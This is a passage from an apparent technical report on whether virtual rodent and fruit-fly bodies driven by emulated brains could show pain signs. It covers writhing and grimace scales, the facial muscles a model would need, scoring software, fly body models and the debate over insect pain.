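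Scoring live rodents already takes a lot of judgement. Deuis and colleagues point out that pain-like behaviours vary in intensity, but observers usually record them as present or absent, and each researcher develops a slightly different cut-off. The observer also has to decide why an animal moved its paw, since it might have been ticklish, grooming or about to walk. Yam and colleagues describe a similar problem with the hot-plate test: rodents may lick their paws or try to escape even when the plate is not heated.

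These problems would be worse with a virtual rodent, because its movements are incomplete. An observer who expected a normal rat might miss a writhe that lacked a belly contraction, while one who had been told that the rat was in pain might count every stretch as a writhe. Hiding the rat's condition from the observer would prevent the second error but not the first.

Software applies the same cut-off every time, but it can make other mistakes. Many programs recognise behaviour from keypoints, tracked positions on the body such as the nose and paws. Bhattasali and colleagues kept the earlier virtual rodent's keypoints in Rat v2 so that it would work with existing recordings of live rats. A program that used the same keypoints could analyse Rat v2 directly. But because none of them is on the tongue, the program might report licking whenever the mouth stayed close to a paw, even though Rat v2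 can't lick. A program trained on video images could make the opposite mistake and miss licking movements if it had learned to identify them by the tongue.

A keypoint program could also overlook a hunch. Merel and colleagues' analysis of the virtual rodent's behaviour, which did not concern pain, shows how this might happen. They reduced the joint angles and joint positions to 15 main patterns each, and added 30 features describing movement at 1 to 25 cycles per second. An algorithm mapped the results, and people labelled the clusters with names such as rearing and running. A ten-minute hunch would barely affect the movement features, and it would affect the posture features only if it resembled one of the main patterns. A two-second writhe would be too slow for these movement features, although the group also used a slower set that could have captured it.

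Software trained on live animals may also misread virtual ones, because they move differently. Merel and colleagues acknowledge that their virtual rodent's movements did not exactly match those of real rats. Software can fail even on live mice if they behave unlike the mice used to develop it. Jones and colleagues' pain score, for example, failed when mice kept their swollen paws still.

A researcher could measure these errors before using an emulated brain. They would script hunches, partial writhes and mouth-to-paw movements, mix them with ordinary stretching and grooming, and have software and people who didn't know which were which label the clips. The physics engine's record of the joint angles would show what the body had done in each clip. If the scorers labelled scripted writhes as writhing no more often than they did ordinary stretches, their failure to see writhing in an emulated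 rat would not be evidence that it wasn't writhing.

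## Facial grimacing

Researchers score a rodent's grimace from photographs, often cropped to the face. Neither the virtual rat nor the whole-body mouse has eyelids, ears, whiskers, a nose or cheeks that move, so an emulated brain connected to either body couldn't grimace.

### The Mouse Grimace Scale

Dale Langford, Jeffrey Mogil and colleagues at McGill University published the Mouse Grimace Scale, the first scale of its kind for a nonhuman animal, in 2010. They filmed mice for 30 minutes before and 30 minutes after injecting acetic acid into the abdomen, as in the writhing test. They took "no pain" stills from the first film and "pain" stills from moments in the second when a mouse was writhing. Specialists in human facial expressions of pain then compared the two sets and chose five action units. The group's manual, *Mouse Grimace Scale (MGS)*, describes them:

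- **Orbital tightening:** the eyelids narrow or close, sometimes with a wrinkle around the eye.
- **Nose bulge:** the skin and muscle around the nose contract, and a rounded bump appears on its bridge.
- **Cheek bulge:** the area between the eye and the whiskers becomes convex.
- **Ear position:** the ears rotate outwards or back, which tends to widen the gap between them.
- **Whisker change:** the whiskers lie back against the cheek or stand forward, and may clump together.

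A scorer gives each of the five facial units 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is moderate and 2 if it is severe. A 1 can also mean that the scorer is unsure. The photograph's score is the average of the five, so a mouse with 2 for its eyes, 1 for its nose, 1 for its cheeks, 2 for its ears and 1 for its whiskers scores 1.4. Researchers usually subtract the same animal's average score from before the painful procedure to get a difference score.

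Seven students learned the scale in an hour and then judged whether mice in unlabelled photographs were in pain. They were right 72 percent of the time on average, and a scorer with a year's experience was right 81 percent. With high-definition video, accuracy rose above 97 percent. Every "pain" photograph showed a mouse in the middle of a writhe, so scoring an animal at a random moment is harder.

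### Which pains produce a grimace

Langford and colleagues tried the scale on 14 standard pain tests. The grimace appeared most reliably when the pain lasted between about ten minutes and a few hours, and it was stronger when the source was deep in the body. For example, injecting zymosan, an irritant made from yeast, into the ankle joint produced a much stronger grimace than injecting it under the skin of the paw.

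Brief tests, such as dipping the tail in hot water, mostly produced no detectable grimace. The experimenters had to restrain the mice for some of these tests, and restraint raised their grimace scores even before the painful stimulus. However, they repeated some tests of superficial pain without restraint and still found no significant change.

Two kinds of nerve injury also produced no grimace 1, 7 or 14 days after surgery. Attaching a clip to the injured paw made no difference. Langford and colleagues suggest that nerve pain may come in short attacks that their photographs missed, or that it may be less unpleasant than pain from deep tissue.

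Other results support the link with pain. Higher doses of cyclophosphamide, a drug that inflames the bladder, produced stronger grimaces, and morphine reduced them. Morphine did not change the faces of healthy mice, so it was not simply relaxing them. In mice with inflamed paws, paracetamol cut the grimace score by more than half but had no detectable effect on sensitivity to touch.

### Damage to the insula

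The most interesting experiment for brain emulation involved the insula, a region of cortex that is active in people during pain with a strong emotional component. Langford and colleagues injected a chemical that kills neurons into the front of the insula on both sides of the brain, and later gave the mice acetic acid. The four mice with damage in the right place grimaced less than six mice that received a harmless injection, but they writhed about as often. Two mice whose injections missed the target did not grimace less.

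Damage to the amygdala or the anterior cingulate cortex did not affect the grimace, although earlier research had linked both regions to the unpleasantness of pain in rodents.

People with damage to the insula sometimes notice pain but are much less bothered by it, a condition called pain asymbolia. Langford and colleagues therefore speculate that the grimace reflects how bad the pain feels. Their result fits that idea, but it comes from only four mice, and it could also mean that the insula helps produce the facial movement without contributing to the feeling.

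Writhing and grimacing depend on partly different brain regions, so an emulation that left out the insula might writhe with a weaker grimace. A complete emulation connected to the virtual rat would also writhe partially without grimacing, but only because the body's face can't move. An observer watching the screen couldn't tell whether a missing insula or an immobile face was responsible.

### The rat's face changes differently

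Sotocinal, Sorge and colleagues (2011), in *The Rat Grimace Scale*, adapted the mouse scale for rats and found that pain flattens a rat's nose and cheeks, which bulge when the rat is comfortable. The opposite happens in mice, whose smooth nose and cheeks bulge when they are in pain. The rat's nose and cheeks always seemed to flatten together, so the rat scale combines them into one action unit, leaving four instead of five.

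The ears and whiskers also differ slightly between rats and mice. When a rat is in pain, its ears fold, curl and angle forwards or outwards until they look pointed, and its whiskers move forward and bunch together. A modeller who copied the mouse's grimace onto the virtual rat would also get the nose and cheeks wrong.

Scorers correctly judged whether a rat was in pain in 81.6 percent of photographs, which is lower than the best result for mice. Sotocinal and colleagues think this is partly because they could not use writhing to confirm that each rat was in pain when it was photographed. They had injected the rats' paws with an irritant and assumed that the pain was continuous.

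The grimace was still detectable six hours after abdominal surgery but not at twelve. After the paw injection, it lasted at least 48 hours in some rats, and it was gone by the seventh day.

### The muscles behind each action unit

The facial nerve controls all the muscles that produce the rodent grimace. *How facial expressions reveal acute pain in domestic animals* (Mota-Rojas, Whittaker and colleagues, 2025) explains that the trigeminal nerve controls the jaw muscles. The virtual rat's only facial actuator moves the jaw, so it corresponds to a nerve that controls none of the grimace's action units.

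Eyelids are the simplest part of a grimace to model. The orbicularis oculi, a muscle that encircles the eye, narrows the opening when it contracts. A body model could imitate this with two hinged eyelids and one actuator for each eye. It would not show the wrinkle around the eye, but a scorer can recognise a closed eye without it.

Ears need more freedom of movement. *Selective Denervation of the Facial Dermato-Muscular Complex in the Rat* describes the levator auris longus, an ear muscle, as thin and large, and the rat's facial muscles as flat compared with those of its limbs. A simulated muscle that pulls along a single line reproduces a flat muscle poorly, but it could still turn a rigid ear. Two axes of rotation per ear would probably be enough for a mouse. A rat's ears also fold and curl, so a virtual rat needs either soft ears or ears made of several hinged pieces.

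Two sets of muscles move the whiskers. According to *Gradient of tactile properties in the rat whisker pad*, the intrinsic muscles push the whiskers forward, and extrinsic muscles probably pull them back. The pad that holds the whiskers also moves. *Circuits in the Ventral Medulla That Phase-Lock Motoneurons* describes one extrinsic muscle, the nasolabialis profundus, that slides the pad forward and opens the nostrils, and two others that slide the pad back.

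Activating the whisker-pad muscles directly can move the whiskers without a command from the brain. *Peripheral optogenetic stimulation induces whisker movement and sensory perception in head-fixed mice* used mice whose whisker-pad muscles contracted in response to light. Shining light on the pad moved the whiskers forward or back. An engineer could test a simulated face in a similar way by activating one muscle at a time.

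A model has to move the whiskers by different amounts to bunch them together, so a single hinge for the whole whisker pad could move them forward but couldn't bunch them. *Evidence for Functional Groupings of Vibrissae across the Rodent Mystacial Pad* identifies two parts of the pad's musculature that probably push the whiskers forward and draw the rows together, although they seem to have no effect on the whiskers furthest back.

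Nose and cheek changes are the hardest to simulate because they involve soft tissue. *The neurobiology of pain and facial movements in rodents* (Domínguez-Oliva, Mota-Rojas and colleagues, 2022) lists the nasolabialis and the levator labii superioris among the muscles that produce the rat's facial expressions. A faithful model would need these muscles to pull on deformable skin and flesh.

If the aim is only to produce a recognisable change, a modeller could use a simpler method and put a small rigid pad, mounted on a sliding joint and moved by an actuator, under the displayed skin of each cheek. Pushing the pads outwards would make a mouse's cheeks bulge, and pulling them inwards would flatten a rat's, with the fur moving too. The pads wouldn't reproduce the creases that scorers also look for, such as the one between a rat's cheek and whisker pad, which disappears when the rat is in severe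 pain.

| Action unit | What produces it in a live rodent | What a body model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Orbital tightening | Orbicularis oculi, around the eye | Hinged eyelids |
| Ear position or shape | Ear muscles, including the levator auris longus | Ears that rotate and, in a rat, also fold |
| Whisker change | Intrinsic muscles around the whiskers and extrinsic muscles of the pad | Whiskers that pivot separately on a sliding pad |
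| Nose and cheek bulging or flattening | Muscles that pull on the skin of the nose, cheeks and upper lip | Deformable tissue, or sliding pads under the skin |

### Why moving the head or jaw doesn't help

A rigid head can turn in any direction without its expression changing. Suppose *p* and *q* are two points on the skull, such as the edges of an upper and a lower eyelid that can't move. When the head rotates by *R* and shifts by *t*, the points move to *Rp* + *t* and *Rq* + *t*. The distance between them is

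|(*Rp* + *t*) − (*Rq* + *t*)| = |*R*(*p* − *q*)| = |*p* − *q*|

because rotation doesn't change lengths. The eye therefore stays equally open, and the ears stay the same distance apart.

Opening the jaw moves only what is attached to it, and the eyelids, ears, whisker pads and bridge of the nose are all part of the upper head. In the virtual rat, the displayed fur might stretch a little near the corner of the mouth, but that wouldn't flatten the nose or move the whiskers.

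Head movements can still create a false grimace in a photograph. If the head tilts by an angle *θ* away from the camera, a flat eye of height *h* appears to have a height of *h* cos *θ*. At 60°, it looks half as tall. The mouse manual assigns the maximum score of 2 to any eye more than half closed, so a steeper tilt could make an open eye look severely tightened. Real eyes are rounded, which weakens the effect. The ears would also help the scorer tell the difference, because turning the head to one side makes the gap between them look narrower, whereas a grimace tends to widen it.

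### Simulated whiskers and faces

Several groups have built parts that could be used in a virtual rodent that grimaces. Some respond to forces, while others only follow movements the modeller supplies.

The whisker models are the closest to what a virtual rat needs. *Toward Goal-Driven Neural Network Models for the Rodent Whisker-Trigeminal System* (2017) describes 31 simulated rat whiskers, between 8 and 60 millimetres long, in the Bullet physics engine. Each whisker is a chain of linked pieces that bends when an object hits it. Forces determine how the whiskers move, but those forces come from collisions. The model has no facial muscles, so it can detect an object but can't push its whiskers forward.

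The simulated whiskers in *Evidence for Functional Groupings* move forward and back along paths that researchers recorded from live animals. No simulated muscle produces the movement, so this is animation. Replaying a recording of a rat in pain would make the whiskers look right without showing that the simulated body could produce the movement itself.

The robot described in *TacWhiskers* (2018) has a better actuator design. Its artificial whiskers sit in an array on a flexible surface. Pulling a tendon compresses the surface and swings the whiskers, and releasing the tendon lets the surface spring back and return them. Even modest compression can bring the tips together, so one tendon and an elastic pad might be enough to make a virtual rat's whiskers bunch.

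For other parts of the face, researchers have better measurements than models. *A New Tool for Quantifying Mouse Facial Expressions* (Le Moëne and Larsson, 2023) describes a tool that tracks seven features of a mouse's profile, covering the eye, ear, mouth, snout and face orientation. Cheese3D, a system from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, uses six cameras to track the whole face in three dimensions. Both systems could provide movements for a controller to imitate, though neither simulates a face.

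Simulated human faces are much more advanced. In 2005, Eftychios Sifakis, Igor Neverov and Ronald Fedkiw built one in which muscles deform soft flesh over a skull, so the expression results from simulated forces. In BabyX, a virtual infant from Mark Sagar's group at the University of Auckland, a simulated nervous system activates facial muscles, but the visible expression comes largely from combining shapes that the modellers prepared in advance.

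Simulating forces matters less for a grimace than for a limp, because a limp depends on how hard each foot presses on the floor, while scorers judge a grimace entirely by its appearance. If an emulated rat's facial motor neurons controlled an animated face like BabyX's, observers could score that face like any other. Nothing in the face would produce a force, so strictly it would have no actuators, and it couldn't show what would happen if a paw pressed against a swollen cheek.

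### Scoring a face with missing parts

Researchers already score pain in mice using only part of the face. In *Evaluation of Spontaneous Pain in a Monosodium Iodoacetate-Induced Mouse Model of Osteoarthritis*, Alnoud, Rios and colleagues (2026) studied damaged knee joints in C57BL/6 mice, a common strain with black fur. They scored the eyes, nose, ears and whiskers but not the cheeks. They also used PainFace, software that scores the same four features automatically. Both methods gave higher scores to the mice with damaged knees than to the control mice on all four test days, so the cheeks were not essential for distinguishing the two groups.

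Dark fur can hide facial features, although *The Utility of Grimace Scales for Practical Pain Assessment in Laboratory Animals* (Mota-Rojas, Olmos-Hernández and colleagues, 2020) reports that better images and a contrasting background seem to solve the problem. A modeller could avoid it by giving a virtual mouse pale fur.

A face with only eyelids and ears would depart more seriously from the scale. Langford and colleagues gave a photograph an overall score only if at least three of the five units were visible. RatsPain, a collection of rat photographs, includes only those for which scorers agreed on at least three of the rat's four units. Eyelids and ears provide two units, and movable whiskers would add a third without any soft tissue. A face with all three is therefore the simplest that would satisfy both rules.

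The score also depends on how the scorer treats missing units. The mouse that scored 1.4 on the full scale averages 1.5 on the other four units if its cheeks are left out. If only the eyelids and ears can move, their scores add up to 4. Dividing by two gives 2.0, the maximum, but counting the three missing units as zeros and dividing by five gives 0.8. The expression is equally strong in every case, so scores from a partial face are comparable only with scores from live animals on the same units.

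A two-unit score might still be fairly precise. Sotocinal and colleagues measured how much each unit changed in 23 rats when the grimace was at its peak. The standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in an average, was between 0.07 and 0.10 for single units and 0.06 for all four combined. If single units have a typical standard error of 0.085 and all pairs are equally correlated, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.33. The standard error for *n* units is then

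*SE* = 0.085 × √[(1 + 0.33(*n* − 1))/*n*]

This gives 0.06 for four units and 0.07 for two. Using two units instead of four would reduce precision only slightly because the units tend to change together. The calculation treats all the units as interchangeable, which fits Sotocinal and colleagues' finding that none of them changed significantly more than the others. Researchers would still need to test a two-unit scale on live rats before using it on virtual ones.

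The current virtual rat's difference score would always be zero. If its fixed ears looked slightly folded, a scorer might give every photograph a 1 for ears, whether or not the emulated brain was responding to an injury.

### From fur to a rendered image

Software would have to find a virtual animal's face before scoring it. Sotocinal and colleagues wrote a program, Rodent Face Finder, that looks for patterns of light and dark typical of eyes and ears. It selects a video frame only if it finds at least one eye and one ear a plausible distance apart. They trained it on about 500 cropped pictures of real eyes and ears. It might find a realistic virtual rat's face, but a smooth cartoon eye could lack the patterns it looks for.

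Scoring pain from a face is harder than finding the face, even with live rats. In *PainSeeker*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe fitting six rats with orthodontic springs and filming them before the treatment and a day after it. Their dataset, RatsPain, has 1,138 photographs, each labelled for pain. Their software, also called PainSeeker, matched the label 74 percent of the time. Since 597 of the photographs were labelled "moderate" or "severe" pain, answering "pain" for every photograph would have been right 52 percent of the time.

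People labelled the photographs using the Rat Grimace Scale, so the 74 percent measures agreement with human scorers, not with how much pain the rats were in. Only six photographs showed severe pain, so the software had very few examples of a severe grimace to learn from.

Head position was a major difficulty. Liu and colleagues point out that most earlier programs learned from frontal or near-frontal photographs, whereas freely moving rats often hide part of the face. A virtual rat would make this problem easier, because the modeller could attach a virtual camera to the skull and get a clear frontal view in every frame.

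The rendered surface might cause more trouble, because scorers look for wrinkles around the eye and creases beside the nose, which a simple rendered skin doesn't have. Software may also rely on details that people don't notice, such as how fur catches the light when the skin underneath moves. A program that works well on camera images could therefore miss a rendered grimace or detect one in a neutral face.

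To test whether the software scores only the expression, an engineer could pose the virtual face with its eyes half closed and render it with different fur colours and lighting. If the score changed, the software would be responding to the rendering. The engineer could then keep the rendering fixed and close the eyes in small steps to check that the score rises.

The engineer could score the eyes without an image, because the physics engine records the angle of each eyelid and the mouse manual sets a numerical cut-off for a score of 2, which is an eye more than half closed. The manual defines the other units by description and example photographs, so someone would have to decide how far an ear must turn to score 1 or 2.

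### When a grimace is misleading

A rodent can be in pain without grimacing. *Behavioral assessment of pain in rodents* warns that the facial changes often disappear within hours to about two days, while the pain may continue. But Alnoud and colleagues' mice were still grimacing 14 days after the injection that damaged their knees. Damage to the infraorbital nerve, which supplies part of the face, raises grimace scores in rats and mice for at least ten days. Langford and colleagues found no grimace after injuries to nerves in the leg, so whether a rodent grimaces may depend as much on where the injury is as on how long the pain lasts.

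The scale can also miss pain in internal organs. Domínguez-Oliva and colleagues describe a study of rats with gut damage from chemotherapy in which grimace scores did not differ significantly and opioids did not change them. The damage may not have been very painful, or the rats may have been in pain without showing it on their faces.

A healthy rodent can look as if it is grimacing. A sleeping mouse closes its eyes, a sniffing mouse may have a bulge on its nose, and a grooming mouse may pull back its ears. The mouse manual advises against scoring photographs of mice that are sleeping, sniffing or grooming. The same caution would apply to an emulated mouse, since a working emulation should also do these things.

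Unpleasant experiences other than pain can produce parts of a pain grimace. Le Moëne and Larsson found that mice narrowed their eyes in response to both painful stimuli and bitter tastes, while pleasant tastes and harmless touch had the opposite effect. Another group had trained software to recognise mouse expressions linked to pain, bitter tastes and sweet tastes. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, a review from September 2026, questions whether these states count as emotions. An emulated mouse that narrowed its eyes might be reacting to a taste or something else it disliked, rather than to pain.

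Stress is hard to separate from pain. *A novel application tunnel in combination with medical training reduces stress* (Schlutt, Riesner and colleagues, 2026) reports that mice showed fewer signs of pain during blood draws when handlers held them in a padded tunnel. The tunnel may have made the procedure less painful, or it may only have calmed the mice.

An injury to the face can also change its appearance directly. Meyer, Kröger and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of three commonly used blood sampling techniques*, found higher grimace scores in mice after taking blood from the cheek or from behind the eye. Both methods can leave the face sore, but they could also cause swelling that narrows the eye or rounds the cheek. A modeller could separate the two effects in a virtual mouse by adding first the swelling alone, then the injury signal alone.

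Grimace scores also vary between strains of mice that are not in pain. According to Mota-Rojas and colleagues' 2020 review, healthy C3H/He mice scored higher than two other strains. A virtual mouse might similarly have an unusual baseline because its designer chose the resting shape of its face. Comparing its scores before and after the simulated injury would remove most of this error.

The same review also describes experiments in which people gave mice consistently lower scores when watching them live than when they later scored them from video. One possible reason is that a still photograph can catch a mouse in the middle of a blink, which looks like orbital tightening, whereas a live observer ignores the blink. If a virtual mouse blinked normally, scorers would need to look at several frames before concluding that it was narrowing its eyes.

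## Fruit fly bodies and the responses of injured flies

An adult fruit fly has no eyelids, and its face is part of a stiff outer skeleton, so an observer could not use a grimace scale on it. Virtual fly bodies are still ahead of virtual rodent bodies in one respect, because researchers have already connected them to models of the fly's whole central nervous system. To judge what such a fly could show, an observer needs to know how live flies respond to harm, which is quite different from how rats respond.

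### Two bodies and the parts that usually move

NeuroMechFly, which a group at the Swiss university EPFL released in 2022, is based on an X-ray scan of an adult female fly. The group divided the scanned skeleton into 65 segments and put joints in the legs, head, antennae, wings, abdomen, proboscis (the extendable mouthparts) and halteres (small organs behind the wings that sense rotation). Each leg has seven degrees of freedom. Earlier work had described six, but the model could replay recorded steps and grooming movements accurately only after the group added a seventh, which lets the leg roll near its second joint.

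Many of these joints stay still in ordinary use. When the group replayed walking and grooming, it moved the legs and fixed everything else in a natural pose. Its walking controllers used only three of the seven degrees of freedom in each leg.

In *NeuroMechFly v2, simulating embodied sensorimotor control in adult Drosophila*, Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues moved the body to MuJoCo and added vision, smell and sticky feet. Each eye has 721 light-sensing units, and each antenna now has three pieces that move separately. A controller sends a target angle to each joint in use and switches the stickiness of each foot on or off. For complex tasks, however, the group usually sent only two numbers, for walking speed and turning, to a lower-level program that moved the legs. A brain connected this way could steer the fly but couldn't make it hold up a particular leg.

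Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, and Google DeepMind built flybody, the other widely used body. According to Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* (2024), it has 67 parts and 66 joints, which give it 102 degrees of freedom. Zhang and colleagues class it as torque-driven, and Janelia says it plans to add muscles and tendons.

Flybody's default settings also leave some body parts idle. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) lists 59 commands for walking, which control the legs, head, abdomen and foot adhesion. The flight task has 12 commands, which control the wings, head, abdomen and wingbeat frequency. Neither set controls both the legs and the wings, so a modeller would have to combine them to reproduce the escape of a live fly, which jumps and then flies off.

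NeuroMechFly v2 can send a controller what the fly sees and smells, which feet touch the ground, and how the joints are moving. It has no sensor for heat or damage, so to simulate the fly on a hot plate, a modeller would have to stimulate the relevant neurons directly.

### Muscles for the forelegs

In *Musculoskeletal simulation of limb movement biomechanics in Drosophila melanogaster*, Özdil, Ning and colleagues (2025) built Hill-type muscles for NeuroMechFly's forelegs. They traced muscle fibres in X-ray scans of flies that held their legs in different positions. Each foreleg has 15 muscle-tendon units: seven in the thorax, six in the coxa (the first leg segment) and two in the femur. These represent 12 of the leg's 19 muscle groups and move seven degrees of freedom at three joints.

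The group had no direct measurements of how hard or how fast most of these muscles can pull. It estimated those values from anatomy and then adjusted them until the simulated leg could reproduce recorded walking and grooming. The simulated muscles may therefore be less accurate for movements unlike these two, such as a sudden withdrawal.

Özdil and colleagues left out the muscles inside the tibia because the scans showed only part of that segment. They also left out the muscles of the trochanter, a short segment near the top of the leg, because the function of those muscles is unclear. The tibia muscles move the foot in a live fly, so the model can lift a foreleg but can't flex its foot. The middle and hind legs have no muscles at all, so the model also lacks the large muscle in each middle leg that helps a fly jump.

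The model also omits contact forces. During simulated grooming, the foreleg makes the right sweeping movement but meets no resistance from the antenna. This is enough to display the movement, but not to show how hard a fly rubs a sore spot.

In the simulation, two opposing muscles near the top of the leg were active in turn during walking, but their activity overlapped during grooming. Tension on both sides of a joint may therefore be normal in a grooming fly and doesn't necessarily protect an injury. Özdil and colleagues also found that three patterns of muscle activity accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation. Limiting a controller to those three patterns could simplify it, but they come from uninjured flies and might not include the muscle activity of an injured fly.

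### Six legs and no face

Flies and rodents differ too much for most rodent pain signs to apply to flies. The grimace is the clearest example. Barron (2026), in *Bees ‘facial expressions’ may be a sign of their inner lives*, calls insect faces "impassive masks" but notes that bumblebees have very mobile mouthparts. After drinking sugar water, bees kept extending their tongues into the air. After tasting dilute salt water, they backed away, shook their heads and wiped their tongues. Dehydrated bees drank the same salt water and then extended their tongues as if it were sugar water, so the movement depended on the bee's condition as well as the taste.

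A fly body might be able to show something similar with its proboscis. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) connected simulated nervous systems, based on one female and one male connectome, to both fly bodies. Sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis extend in all five runs with each connectome. But this is a response to food, and Barron's experiments were about liking and disliking, so neither provides a fly version of the pain grimace.

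Guarding also looks different on six legs. Suppose a fly of weight *W* stands with its feet evenly spaced around its centre of mass, so that each foot carries *W*/6. If it lifts its left middle leg, the left front and left hind legs can carry *W*/4 each while the right legs still carry *W*/6 each, so the fly stays balanced without leaning. A rat usually has to lean to lift a hind paw, so an observer who looked for a lean would probably notice guarding in the rat but miss it in the fly.

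A leg that a fly keeps its weight off is more obvious when the fly walks. Insects often walk with a tripod gait, in which the front and hind legs on one side step together with the middle leg on the other. If one of the three feet on the ground stops bearing weight, only two support the body until the next step. The fly then has to change the timing of its other legs or rely on its sticky feet.

Adhesion also complicates the measurement of load. In NeuroMechFly v2, it presses a foot against the surface, and the surface pushes back. Suppose the adhesion at each foot equals the fly's weight, *W*. A foot that carries a sixth of the weight then has a contact force of 1.17*W*, and a foot that carries none but still sticks has a contact force of 1.00*W*. When a leg stops carrying weight, its contact force therefore falls by only 14 percent. An observer would have to subtract the adhesion before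 looking for guarding.

### What flies do when something harms them

Flies jump when they touch a hot copper plate or when a hot laser beam hits them, according to Asterisk's *The Case for Insect Consciousness*. Whether a virtual fly can jump depends mainly on how hard its middle legs can push. Suppose a 1-milligram fly has to reach a speed *v* of 0.3 metres per second while its legs extend by a distance *d* of 1 millimetre. Its average acceleration is

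*v*²/2*d* = 45 m/s²

Including gravity, the force the legs have to produce is about 55 micronewtons, between five and six times the fly's weight, for about 7 milliseconds. If only the two middle legs push, each supplies about 27 micronewtons. Live flies can produce around 100 micronewtons at the tip of the tibia, so the required force is realistic. An engineer could check whether the virtual leg's actuators can produce it.

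In Muñoz Arias's simulation, when a disc expanded on one side of the walking fly, the network built from the male connectome activated the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers escape. A separate detector, which Muñoz Arias added to read the escape neurons, signalled take-off in all 16 runs of each of 12 conditions. The female network never triggered the detector. This shows that the male wiring can carry an escape command, but the simulation stopped at the take-off signal and did not show legs pushing the fly off the ground. The expanding disc also imitates an approaching predator, not an injury.

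A fly can also withdraw a leg. Both bodies have the joints for this, although a controller has to switch off a foot's adhesion before lifting it. Muñoz Arias found a different reflex, in which the leg stiffens against a push instead of pulling away from harm. When something pushed a joint, sensory neurons that detect the leg's position activated motor neurons that resisted the push.

Grooming is the response that NeuroMechFly supports best. When the EPFL group replayed a recording of a fly cleaning its antennae, the contact forces reached about three times the fly's weight. When the group replaced the scanned legs and antennae with simple sticks, the feet and antennae no longer touched. Simplifying the body to save computing time could therefore make it impossible for the fly to rub a sore antenna.

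Some effects of injury last much longer than a jump. Asterisk reports that uninjured flies try to escape at 42 °C, and flies that have lost a leg at 38 °C. Researchers call a response to a normally harmless stimulus allodynia, and a stronger response to a harmful one hyperalgesia. Almost all insect research on either has used fruit flies, but *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia* extends it to ants.

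To detect hypersensitivity, an observer would have to apply the same stimulus before and after the injury and count how often the fly tries to escape. At 40 °C, for example, an uninjured fly should usually stay put and an injured one should try to leave. Either fly body could show the difference as long as it can jump or run. Joints and actuators can't produce hypersensitivity by themselves, however, and as with a lasting limp, the nervous system is the harder requirement to meet.

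*Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* reports that flies can also learn to avoid an odour after a single pairing with electric shock, and still avoid it 24 hours later. NeuroMechFly v2 can smell and walk, so it could show this avoidance, but an emulated brain with fixed synapses would have no obvious way to learn it.

The table shows which of these responses each body could express. It leaves aside whether any existing nervous system model would produce them.

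| Response | NeuroMechFly | flybody |
|---|---|---|
| Jumping | Probably, if the middle legs can push hard enough | Probably, if the middle legs can push hard enough |
| Flying away | Not in ordinary use, because modellers use this body for walking | Yes, but the default walking settings omit the wings |
| Withdrawing a leg | Yes | Yes |
| Grooming an antenna | Yes | Probably |
| Lasting hypersensitivity | Yes, as more frequent escape attempts | Yes, as more frequent escape attempts |
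| Larval rolling | No | No |

### Rolling needs a larva

A fruit fly larva is a soft, legless maggot. When a hot probe touches it or a parasitic wasp stabs it, it bends into a C shape and rolls sideways, often several times. Researchers use rolling as a standard measure of nociception in larvae, but adult flies don't roll.

In a rough calculation, if a larva 4 millimetres long and 0.8 millimetres wide bends into a half circle and its midline keeps its length, its outer wall becomes 31 percent longer and its inner wall 31 percent shorter. If the larva stays bent while it rolls, each strip of its body wall has to shorten and stretch once per turn, which the hard segments of an adult body can't do.

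Emulating a larva would therefore require a separate soft body, with muscles in its wall and sensors that register how far each part has contracted. *Anatomy and Neural Pathways Modulating Distinct Locomotor Behaviors in Drosophila Larva* describes neurons that may signal when the muscles of one segment have finished contracting, which helps the movement spread to the next. A rigid body would not give those neurons realistic input.

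### The dispute over limping

In 1984, Craig Eisemann and colleagues published an influential case against insect pain. Reducing Suffering's *Which Stimuli Are Painful to Invertebrates?* quotes their central observation: "No example is known to us of an insect showing protective behavior" towards an injured body part, such as limping after a leg injury. They also described ants that walked normally on a crushed leg and male mantises that kept mating while the female ate them.

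Meghan Barrett and Bob Fischer have since replied point by point. According to Rowe's *Research Summary*, they argue that the 1984 paper relied on anecdotes and that more careful observation has weakened several of them. In one experiment, for instance, only 0.63 percent of badly injured black soldier fly larvae tried to eat their own wounds, although Eisemann and colleagues had cited self-cannibalism as an example of how insects behave after injury. Faunalytics' *It’s Time To Stop Assuming That Insects Don’t Feel Pain* adds that anecdotes tend to be about the most memorable cases, such as a locust that keeps eating while a mantis eats it.

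Barrett and Fischer also give counterexamples. Injured crickets have groomed their wounds instead of mating or feeding. Mantises stung by a velvet ant let go of it and groomed the site of the sting. Some insects change their gait after an injury, possibly to take weight off the injured part. This last example is the most relevant to limping, but a changed gait can have other causes.

Their most important point for virtual flies is that an insect in pain would have no reason to limp if sparing the leg brought no relief. A rat that spares an inflamed ankle takes pressure off the sore tissue, but an insect's leg is a stiff tube with the muscles inside it, and nobody has published much on how load affects an injured one. Live mammals can also hide a limp from predators or ignore an injury in a crisis, so even in animals that do limp, the absence of a limp is weak evidence that they are not in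 pain.

Barrett and Fischer think it is still an open question whether insects feel pain. They agree with Eisemann and colleagues' 1984 paper that people should treat insects cautiously in the meantime. That recommendation gets much less attention than the paper's scepticism.

### Heated antennae

Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024), in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, tested whether an insect tends the part of its body that has been hurt. They used 82 bumblebees from seven colonies. They touched one antenna of 30 bees with a soldering iron heated to 65 °C and one antenna of 28 others with an unheated iron, and did not touch the antennae of the remaining 24. They then recorded each bee's grooming for 25 minutes.

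The table gives the average time that bees in the first two groups spent grooming each antenna during the first two minutes.

| Treatment | Touched antenna | Other antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Heated iron | 6.65 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Unheated iron | 1.19 seconds | 0.55 seconds |

Bees with a heated antenna directed about 90 percent of their antennal grooming to that antenna. Bees touched with an unheated iron directed about 68 percent to the touched antenna, but the difference between their two antennae was not statistically significant. Untouched bees groomed each antenna for about 0.57 seconds.

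The effect was small and brief. Even in the first two minutes, the bees spent less than 6 percent of their time grooming the heated antenna, and individual bees varied widely. Over the full 25 minutes, bees groomed the touched antenna more than the other, whether or not the iron had been hot. Gibbons and colleagues suggest that nociception may have stopped after about two minutes, because the temperature they chose does no lasting damage. They also suspect that stress from handling suppressed some grooming.

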